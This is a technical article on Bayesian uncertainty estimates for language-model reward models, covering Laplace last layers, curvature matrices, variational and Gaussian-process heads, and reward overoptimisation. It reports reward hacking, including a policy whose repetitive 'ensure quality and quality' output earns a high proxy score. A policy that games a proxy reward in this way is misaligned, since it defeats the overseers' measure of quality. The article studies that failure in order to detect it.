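# Dropout, Laplace and last-layer Bayesian uncertainty for language-model reward models

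## Reward models, their errors and their uncertainty

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of text. A higher score should mean a response that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF produces far more responses than people could read and judge, so the reward model scores them instead. But the reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons, and its scores can be badly wrong on responses unlike those in that set.

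One remedy is to report an uncertainty estimate with each score. Users of the reward model can then discount a high but uncertain score, or send the response to a person to review. This only works if the estimate is larger where the score is less reliable.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Raters usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one instead of scoring each. To learn a scoring function from these choices, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which converts an internal vector into word probabilities, with a linear layer that has a single output. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses the output at the last token as the score. The vector that feeds the new layer is the *embedding* of the prompt and response.

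The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the trainable weights. The model assumes that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

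The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds of the preference, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, puts it. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the observed picks most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

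$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the $N$ comparisons in the dataset. A pair that the model orders correctly with a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum. The same gap in the wrong direction adds about 2.13.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both responses share a prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and neither does a comparison of raw scores from two reward models. Members of an ensemble can also drift apart by arbitrary constants and appear to disagree when they rank every response alike. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a training term that pulls scores towards zero to prevent this.

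### What happens when something optimises the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ responses from a language model (the *policy*), score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means a harder search for high scores. The usual measure of that pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tells how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-$n$ the standard formula is

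$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

though Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, point out that later work showed it to be only an upper bound. It grows slowly: about 6 at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard objective rewards a high average score and charges for distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

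$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known optimal policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates a response by $\delta$, this policy inflates the response's weight by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ before normalisation. When $\beta$ is small, a modest error on a rare kind of response can make that kind of response common.

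Both procedures search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while actual quality falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* reward model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls.

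Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls mainly because optimisation carries responses out of the region the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy would go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because selecting for the proxy would still raise the gold score, only by less than the proxy score. This is their interpretation of the curve, and they did not measure it separately. If it is right, the responses the proxy overrates should be unfamiliar ones, which is the reason to hope that an estimate of uncertainty could help.

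More training data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over that five-hundredfold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by about 40%. The other common safeguard is the KL penalty in the objective above, which the InstructGPT developers added to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted much like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The KL penalty also does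 not distinguish good departures from bad ones, which an uncertainty estimate might do.

### One response, two verdicts

Yang and colleagues report an extreme case in full. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model for thousands of steps, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences as the gold reward model. The proxy score rose throughout, but the gold score collapsed after the first few thousand steps.

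One prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The overtrained policy's response began with a vague sentence about judging companies by their donations and sponsorships, moved on to what companies should "ensure", and then repeated "ensure quality and quality" and close variants for most of its length. It never named a company. The proxy scored this response at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

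The proxy rated the text very highly and the gold model rated it low, and in this case the text alone shows that the low score is right. The size of the gap, 8, has no meaning because the two models need not share a zero point or a scale. The proxy had learned from pairs of ordinary responses that the policy wrote before this training, and text like this was presumably rare or absent among them. A useful uncertainty estimate would have attached a wide margin to the proxy's score of 7.1.

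### Noise in the labels and ignorance in the model

Two quite different things can make a preference hard to predict. Raters may disagree, or one rater may choose differently on different days. More data will not remove this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Or the model may not have seen enough relevant comparisons, which is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the prompt with its two responses, and suppose that several settings of the weights $\theta$ remain plausible after training. The total variance of the label then splits in two:

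$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

When the model's overall prediction for a pair is 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.25, but it can divide differently into epistemic and aleatoric terms. If every plausible setting of the weights gives 50%, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.25, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among raters. If half the plausible settings give 90% and the other half 10%, the epistemic term is 0.16 and the aleatoric term is 0.09. Further comparisons would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case, by showing which half of the settings is right.

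Under the Bradley–Terry model, aleatoric uncertainty lies entirely in the comparison. The score $r_\theta(x,y)$ is a fixed function of the prompt and response. Randomness enters when the rater chooses between two responses, preferring one to the other with probability equal to the sigmoid of their score difference. *RewardUQ* concludes that, if one accepts this model, any uncertainty about the score itself is epistemic. Aouad and colleagues simulated this noise in one set of runs by sampling labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, although the gold scores stayed the same.

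Some researchers make a different assumption about raters. They have the reward model output a mean and a variance for each score and treat the score as a random draw from that Gaussian. The extra noise flattens the sigmoid, so every preference probability approaches 50% as the noise grows. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classes the resulting variance as aleatoric, a sign of ambiguity in the human data. Such a model can output a large variance on a familiar question that divides its raters, but it need not do so on gibberish. A variance reported with a reward can therefore reflect either rater disagreement or unfamiliar input, depending on the model.

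### A distribution over weights

The phrase "plausible settings of the weights" has an exact meaning in Bayesian statistics. Start with a *prior* $p(\theta)$, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines it with the comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ into a *posterior*,

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

which gives high probability to weights that explain the raters' picks without being extreme. The single most probable setting is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, setting $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. With a Gaussian prior, finding it means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. That is ordinary regularised training, so a standard reward model already is, approximately, the MAP one. What it lacks is any record of the other weights that would have fitted the data nearly as well.

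The *predictive variance* supplies this for one response at a time:

$$\Lambda(x,y) = \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

One way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to draw many settings of its weights from the posterior, score the same response with each, and measure how much the scores vary. The scores should agree where the training comparisons constrain them. The hope is that they vary widely where few comparisons do, as on repetitive text such as pages of "ensure quality and quality".

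No one can compute the posterior exactly for a model of realistic size. Normalizing it requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which has a billion dimensions for a reward model with a billion weights. The sigmoid in the likelihood rules out a closed form even for a linear model. Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian over all the weights is also impractical, because the covariance matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries. Since the matrix is symmetric, only about half of them need to be stored, but at four bytes each that would still take about two exabytes. Every practical method therefore approximates, and most treat nearly all of the weights as known.

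### Three ways to say that a score is wrong

Whether the predictive variance rises where the reward model is wrong depends on how errors are identified. The cheapest way is to use a gold reward model. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all, too many for human raters to label. A gold model can therefore reveal errors in the responses that heavy optimisation reaches. But it is also a neural network trained on human preferences. If it and the proxy both overrate long answers, the experiment will miss the error. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

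Fresh labels from ordinary raters, used in place of a simulated human's, can show whether the reward model predicts new choices by the kind of people who trained it. These labels are noisy, and a single label may contradict the model by chance, so a fair test needs several labels per pair or a great many pairs. Fresh labels also can't reveal the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. New raters watching from the same angle would have approved of it too.

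Detecting errors that a reward model learned from its raters requires a better judge, such as a physician for a medical answer, unit tests for a program, or a known solution for a math problem. These expert and checkable labels are either expensive or limited to subjects where a check exists. They are also a harder test of epistemic uncertainty than the other two judges, because more comparisons from the same mistaken raters would make the model more confident in the same mistake.

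### One model instead of several

Most work on uncertain rewards trains several reward models separately and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble of five full models requires five training runs and five evaluations of every response, and the models may still share failures. Single-model methods try to estimate uncertainty from one trained network by putting a posterior on its last layer only, fitting a Gaussian over the small adapter matrices used in fine-tuning, or randomly switching off units during scoring (dropout). According to Hahami and colleagues, the last-layer version requires one ordinary evaluation plus one matrix–vector product. Zhang and colleagues, however, consider many Bayesian methods too computationally demanding for widespread real-time use.

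A variance estimate that takes little compute is of little use if it is uninformative, and Hahami and colleagues note that the variance helps only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty. A higher gold score after penalising uncertain responses is indirect evidence that it does, since a penalty might also help just by making the search more conservative. Evaluations should directly test whether the predictive variance rises on responses where gold or expert labels contradict the reward model, and measure how much compute it adds to scoring each response.

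## A Bayesian last layer on a fixed backbone

The smallest useful posterior for a reward model covers only its final layer. The language model below that layer, the *backbone*, turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into an embedding $z$ with $d$ entries. The reward head then computes the score $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top z$, where $\theta$ contains only the head's $d$ weights. The backbone is treated as known. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, put such a posterior on a reward model built from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Its head has about 512 weights, few enough to compute the curvature of the loss exactly.

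### The curvature and variance of a linear head

Let comparison $i$ have embedding $z_i^+$ for the preferred response and $z_i^-$ for the other, and let $\Delta_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision $\lambda$, which means that each weight has a prior variance of $1/\lambda$. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\theta^\top \Delta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^\top\theta.$$

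The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the comparisons. Training code usually averages the loss instead, and the penalty must then be divided by $N$ to keep the same prior. *RewardUQ* writes its training objective with an average and its curvature with a sum but uses the same $\lambda$ in both, so the two formulas, taken literally, imply prior precisions that differ by a factor of $N$.

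Differentiating once gives

$$\nabla L = -\sum_i \big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta_i)\big)\,\Delta_i + \lambda\theta.$$

Each comparison pulls the weights along its own $\Delta_i$, and the pull fades as the model becomes surer of the right answer. Differentiating again gives the curvature

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma'(\theta^\top\Delta_i) = p_i(1-p_i),$$

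where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the observed pick. High curvature in some direction means that moving the weights that way would quickly spoil the fit, so the data determine them well there. The factor $w_i$ is 0.25 for a pair that the model considers a coin flip, 0.105 for a score gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. A comparison whose outcome was never in doubt says little about the exact weights.

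Every term in $H$ is positive semidefinite and $\lambda I$ is positive definite, so $L$ has a single minimum, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. The curvature over all the weights of a network comes with no such guarantee, which is one of the reasons Cercola and colleagues give for stopping at the last layer. Around the minimum the gradient vanishes and

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

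Exponentiating the negative of this gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. This is the Laplace approximation. The score is linear in $\theta$, so its predictive variance follows at once:

$$\Lambda(x,y) = z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that the embedding has two features, the number of concrete examples in a response and its length in hundreds of words. In each of 100 training pairs, one response gives one example and the other gives none, and both have 300 words, so the embeddings are $(1,3)$ and $(0,3)$. Raters prefer the response with the example in 72 pairs.

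Every $\Delta_i$ is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the sign drops out of $\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $100\,\sigma(\theta_1) - 72 + \theta_1 = 0$, which has the solution $\theta_1 \approx 0.90$. The length weight $\theta_2$ is 0, because only the prior acts on it. The model predicts that the response with the example wins 71% of the time, a little under the observed 72% because the prior pulls $\theta_1$ towards zero. Each $w_i$ is therefore about $0.711 \times 0.289 \approx 0.206$, and

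$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 21.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.046 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The comparisons reduced the variance of the first weight from 1 to about 0.05 but left the variance of the second at its prior value.

The labels affect $H$ only through $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. If the raters had preferred the other response in 72 pairs, $\theta_1$ would be $-0.90$ and both variances would be the same. The posterior's variances therefore measure how much comparing the raters did in each direction and can't show whether the raters were wrong.

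### The variance of a score and the variance of a comparison

The score of the response $(1,3)$ has a variance of $0.046 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 3^2 \approx 9.05$, or a standard deviation of about 3. That looks like near-total ignorance. Yet the model knows quite well how this response compares with $(0,3)$. The variance of the gap between two scores uses the difference of the embeddings,

$$\mathrm{Var}[r - r'] = (z-z')^\top H^{-1} (z-z'),$$

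and here it is 0.046, a standard deviation of 0.22. Nearly all the variance of the single score comes from the weight on length. Both responses have the same length, so it cancels.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, consider uncertainty about a single Bradley–Terry score ill-posed for a related reason, which is that comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. Even infinite data would not determine that constant, so it is hard to say what a prior over reward models should be. The objection is weaker for a linear head, because the Gaussian prior constrains whatever the data leave undetermined. This makes the variance well defined, although part of it then reflects only the prior.

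That part can cause serious errors. Suppose a third response, $(1,1)$, has one example and 100 words. Its single-score standard deviation is 1.02, about a third of that of the 300-word response, although no response in the training set had 100 words. The prior is centred on zero weights, so an embedding near the origin always gets a small variance, even if it is unlike the training data. Subtracting this standard deviation from the score would therefore penalise longer responses. The gap between $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ has a standard deviation of 2, which correctly reflects that the model has not learned how the change in length affects the score. When choosing among responses to one prompt, it therefore seems better to measure uncertainty against a reference response to the same prompt.

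*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) works with differences from the start. Its algorithm asks raters to compare the pair with the largest $\sqrt{(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')}$. The theory also requires the weights to sum to zero so that the data can identify them. This constraint suits features for which adding a constant to every weight changes nothing. But in the example above, it would force the weight on length to about $-0.9$ without any evidence about length.

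*RewardUQ* instead builds its bounds on a preference from two single-score intervals. The upper bound pairs the highest plausible score for one response with the lowest for the other, and the lower bound does the reverse. With intervals of one standard deviation, the preference probability for the pair in the example would be between 0.6% and 99.9%. Using the variance of the gap between the two scores narrows this range to 66% to 75%. The standard deviation of the gap can never exceed the sum of the two scores' standard deviations, so the bounds in *RewardUQ* are never too narrow for the posterior they are computed from, but they can be far too wide.

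Cercola and colleagues also use the uncertainty of comparisons. Their system draws a set of responses and picks a strong one by sampling weights from the posterior. It then picks a rival, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how far this choice favours a high score over a large variance in the win probability. After 1,400 comparisons, labelled by another reward model instead of people, accuracy on unseen pairs was 59.7% at the best setting, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. In a single longer run with 3,500 comparisons, it was 63.5% against 54.9%, but the best setting was then $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the variance when choosing the rival. Choosing the rival by variance alone gave 58.7%. The selection method therefore helped, but these results don't show that the variance is larger where the reward model is wrong.

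### Directions that no comparison touched

In a direction where every $\Delta_i$ is zero, the variance is $1/\lambda$, so it depends only on the chosen value of $\lambda$. A construction by Das and colleagues can show how much depends on that choice, although they used it to prove that a learner who samples prompts uniformly at random can fail badly and did not apply it to uncertainty estimates.

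There are $N$ prompts with two responses each. For all but one prompt, the difference between the better and the worse response is $(1, 0)$. For the odd one out, it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ with $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so the better response wins by $\log(N-1)$ at every prompt. With 10,000 prompts, this margin is 9.2. If the learner samples 100 of them, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and that all 100 raters pick the better response. The head then learns a positive weight on the first feature and nothing about the second, so it scores the wrong response higher at the odd prompt.

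Fitting the Laplace posterior to those 100 comparisons with $\lambda = 1$ gives a predicted gap of 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49 for an ordinary pair, and $-1.7$ with a standard deviation of 0.90 for the odd pair. The standard deviation is almost twice as large where the model is wrong, but it is still much too small, since the posterior puts about 97% probability on the wrong ranking of the odd pair. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the prediction for the odd pair becomes $-3.6$ with a standard deviation of 8.8, which is wide enough to allow for the true gap of 9.2, about 1.5 standard deviations away.

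The comparisons provide no direct evidence about which $\lambda$ is right along a direction they don't cover. They provide some evidence about how large the weights are in other directions, and using the same $\lambda$ for every direction assumes that the unseen weights are of similar size. The resulting variance may well rank responses sensibly from familiar to unfamiliar, while its absolute size means little.

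### Dropping the weights from the curvature

The factors $w_i$ depend on the current $\theta$. If new comparisons keep arriving and $\theta$ changes after each batch, every $w_i$ changes too, and the whole sum has to start again. Without them, a new comparison simply adds one matrix $\Delta\Delta^\top$ to a running total. Das and colleagues keep the weights in the theoretical version of their algorithm, but according to *RewardUQ* they drop them in practice, and *RewardUQ* does the same. The curvature becomes

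$$\tilde H = \lambda I + \sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top.$$

Since $w_i$ is at most $1/4$, omitting the weights overstates the precision that comes from the data at least fourfold. In the two-feature example, the variance of the first weight falls from 0.046 to 0.0099, while the second stays at 1. If every comparison were close to a coin flip, a user could correct most of the error by rescaling the uncertainty and adjusting $\lambda$. Rescaling doesn't help when pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose 100 comparisons along one direction are near coin flips and 100 along another have a score gap of 4. With $\lambda=1$, the weighted precisions are 26 and 2.8. Without the weights, both are 101, so the two directions appear equally certain.

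The shortcut saves very little computation if developers train the reward model once and never update it, because calculating all the $w_i$ takes one pass over stored embeddings.

### Counting responses instead of comparisons

A different matrix appears in Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They start from the idea that pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a language model general-purpose embeddings, whereas the head's weights depend strictly on the preference data. If so, unreliable scores should come mostly from the head. Their uncertainty for a response is

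$$U = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(z_i^+ z_i^{+\top} + z_i^- z_i^{-\top}\big),$$

where $b$ is the same for all responses. The formula looks much like the standard deviation above, but $M$ adds up single embeddings where $H$ adds up differences. A little algebra shows what this changes:

$$M = \lambda I + \tfrac12\sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top + \tfrac12\sum_i (z_i^+ + z_i^-)(z_i^+ + z_i^-)^\top.$$

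The middle term is half the unweighted curvature. The last term contains what the two responses have in common, which a comparison gives no information about. That term would belong there if raters had given each response its own numerical score.

In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 300 \\ 300 & 1801 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the diagonal of $M^{-1}$ is about 0.020 and 0.001. So $M$ treats the weight on length as the better known of the two, by a factor of almost 18, although no rater ever compared responses of different lengths. $H$ has it the other way round. The table sets out the consequences, with $b = 1$ and "gap" meaning the difference between two scores.

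| | $H$ | $\tilde H$ (no weights) | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weight on examples | 0.046 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| Variance of the weight on length | 1 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Standard deviation of the score of $(1,3)$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the gap, $(1,3)$ against $(0,3)$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of the gap, $(0,6)$ against $(0,3)$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

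The last row matters most for overoptimisation. A policy that doubled the length of its responses would move into a region where the comparisons provide no information, and only $H$ reflects this. With the same $\lambda$ and $b=1$, $M$ can never give a larger uncertainty than $H$, because $w_i \le 1/4$ makes the middle term of $M$ alone at least twice the data term of $H$. A larger $b$ corrects the overall size of the uncertainty but doesn't change the order of the responses.

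$M$ is still a reasonable measure of novelty. A response whose embedding points in a direction that no training response had will get a large $U$, just as it gets a large variance from $H$. $U$ and the variance from $H$ differ on features that vary between pairs but rarely within them, such as the topic of the prompt. Length may also be such a feature, depending on how the developers collected their pairs.

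When they train a policy, Zhang and colleagues also subtract the score of a reference response, such as one that raters had chosen. Their penalty then depends on the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and the reference responses. They introduced the subtraction to keep the penalty from becoming too pessimistic. It also helps by cancelling features that both sets share, but it does not fix $M$ itself.

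### What the theorem behind the estimator assumes

Zhang and colleagues support $U$ with a theorem, their Theorem 3.1. With probability $1-\delta$, they state, the distance between the true reward $r^*$ and the estimated reward satisfies

$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \le b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z} + \text{const}.$$

It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its *neural tangent kernel* is positive definite. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs. If the initial weights are suitably scaled, training moves each weight of an extremely wide network so little that the network behaves like a linear model in those gradients. When the kernel is positive definite, this linear model can fit any labels on distinct training inputs.

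A real reward model has embeddings of a few thousand entries, and its developers usually fine-tune the entire backbone. In their gold-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on demonstrations, then trained it on comparisons for up to three epochs. They defend the assumptions by citing earlier work that had some success describing language-model fine-tuning with similar kernels. That work makes the approximation plausible for some fine-tuning runs but doesn't establish that it holds for this reward model, especially on responses far from the training data, where a linear approximation can err most.

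The additive constant is a more serious problem. In the proof, the true reward equals a linear function of the embedding plus a correction for the difference between the initial backbone weights and the ideal ones. This correction contains the gradient of the embedding at each response, so it varies between responses. The proof bounds it by a constant, which Zhang and colleagues drop when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. But the correction itself may be tiny for ordinary responses and large for strange ones, and it is the part of the error that comes from a bad representation.

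There is also a gap in the step that produces $b$. The proof borrows a result about generalised linear bandits, in which every observation is a noisy label for one feature vector. It claims that

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_M^2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\,\|G(\hat\theta)\|^2_{M^{-1}},$$

where $\|v\|_A^2$ means $v^\top A v$, $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of the link function, and $G(\hat\theta)$ sums the errors in the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by its embedding. For pairs, the two errors are equal and opposite, so $G$ depends on $\theta$ only through the differences $\Delta_i$. Now add to $\hat\theta$ any vector $v$ that is perpendicular to all of them. The right-hand side stays the same, while the left-hand side can grow without limit. In the two-feature example $v = (0,1)$ does this, and length is the very weight that $M$ wrongly counts as known. If the differences cover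 every direction, a similar bound holds with a larger $b$. Otherwise the theorem fails even for a network of infinite width.

$U$ may still be useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues set $b^2$ by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15, so they do not rely on the theorem for the size of the uncertainty. The evidence for $U$ comes from their experiments with a gold reward model, in which $U$ rose as the proxy and gold rewards moved apart.

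### Learning the covariance during training

The Laplace approximation takes the covariance from the curvature after training. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead make the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of the head's weights trainable parameters. They maximise a lower bound on the probability of the data, averaged over the uncertain weights. Their classification bound relies on Jensen's inequality, and applying the same inequality to the Bradley–Terry loss gives the training objective

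$$\frac1N\left[-\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(m^\top\Delta_i - \tfrac12\Delta_i^\top S\,\Delta_i\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(m,S)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,\lambda^{-1}I)\big)\right].$$

This is the ordinary loss with half of each score gap's variance subtracted from that gap, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The loss term favours a small $S$, and the penalty keeps $S$ from shrinking to zero.

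In the two-feature example, the variance of the weight on examples is about 0.024, roughly half the Laplace value, because the bound is loose. Harrison and colleagues say that their classification bound is not tight. The variance of the weight on length is still exactly 1, because no comparison provides information about that weight and the KL term alone determines it. A variational layer therefore changes the fitted variance but not which directions the data inform.

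Developers can train such a layer together with the backbone or add it afterwards to frozen features. Either way, training needs no sampling, and the extra computation grows at most with the square of the embedding's width. Harrison and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They scored each network by the probability that it was more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 0.946, last-layer Laplace 0.965, the jointly trained variational layer 0.969, and the one added to frozen features 0.943. With photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, all four scored between 0.893 and 0.900. For both the ordinary network and the variational layer, they used the highest class probability to measure uncertainty,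 so the experiment did not directly test the predictive variance.

They also trained the layer on film-review embeddings from the language model OPT-175B. With few training examples, the layer's predicted probabilities of a positive review were better calibrated than those of a small neural network on the same embeddings. This task is closer to reward modelling, but each review has its own label, so the problem of shared features does not arise.

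### Gaussian-process heads

A linear head assumes that reward follows a straight line in each feature, and more care with $H$ does not remove this weakness. When a response with ten examples and 300 words, $(10,3)$, is compared with one that has no examples, the predicted gap is ten times 0.90 and its standard deviation is ten times 0.22. The gap is therefore more than four standard deviations, the same as for one example against none. If a developer subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the gap, the penalised gap keeps growing with the number of examples for any $\beta$ below about 4.2. Readers might prefer two examples to one but be annoyed by ten. Gao and colleagues suspect that this kind of error is behind overoptimisation, and the variance of a linear head misses it because that variance is calculated as if the linear trend were correct.

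A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption, namely that inputs close together have similar outputs. Xu and colleagues use a version called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process. Their preference model reads the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs a score gap directly, which avoids the ambiguity of single scores. From the final hidden state $h$ they compute $D$ random features,

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2\sigma_k^2/D}\;\cos(Wh + c),$$

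where the random entries of $W$ and $c$ stay fixed, and $\sigma_k^2$ sets the overall scale. A linear layer on $\phi(h)$ produces the gap $g$. After training, one more pass over the data gives a covariance

$$\Sigma = \Big(\tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

This has the same form as $H^{-1}$, with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$ and $\phi_i$ in place of $\Delta_i$.

Because the features use a cosine, their inner product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ is approximately $\sigma_k^2\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, which depends only on the distance between $h$ and $h'$. An input far from all the training pairs has features almost perpendicular to theirs, so its variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ rises to the prior value of about $\sigma_k^2/\tau$. This happens in every direction, even one along which the comparisons showed a clear trend. The variance also rises in a gap between two clusters of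 training pairs, where a linear head's variance would not.

Xu and colleagues report the uncertainty as $u = \sqrt{1 + s\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}$, where $s$ is a scaling factor, and divide the gap by it. With $u = 1.4$, a gap of 2 becomes 1.43 and the predicted preference drops from 88% to 81%. Dividing by $u$ moves predictions towards 50% but never reverses them. The model was right on 79.3% of held-out pairs, slightly below the 80.1% for the same network with an ordinary head. They then used $u$ to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

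### When different responses share an embedding

All these heads receive only the embedding, so if the backbone maps two responses to the same $z$, they get the same score and variance, whatever the head's posterior. If the two embeddings are close but not identical, the standard deviations of their scores under $H$ differ by at most $\|z-z'\|/\sqrt\lambda$. A new kind of response whose embedding lies very close to that of a familiar one therefore gets about the same standard deviation. This is usually called *feature collapse*.

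Suppose the backbone in the example recorded only whether a response contained business vocabulary suited to the question, and not whether it named a company or made sense. The overtrained policy's "ensure quality and quality" would then have the same embedding as a decent answer, so the head would give it a decent answer's score with a small margin of error. This could happen even if every label were correct, because the embedding lacks the information needed to tell the two responses apart.

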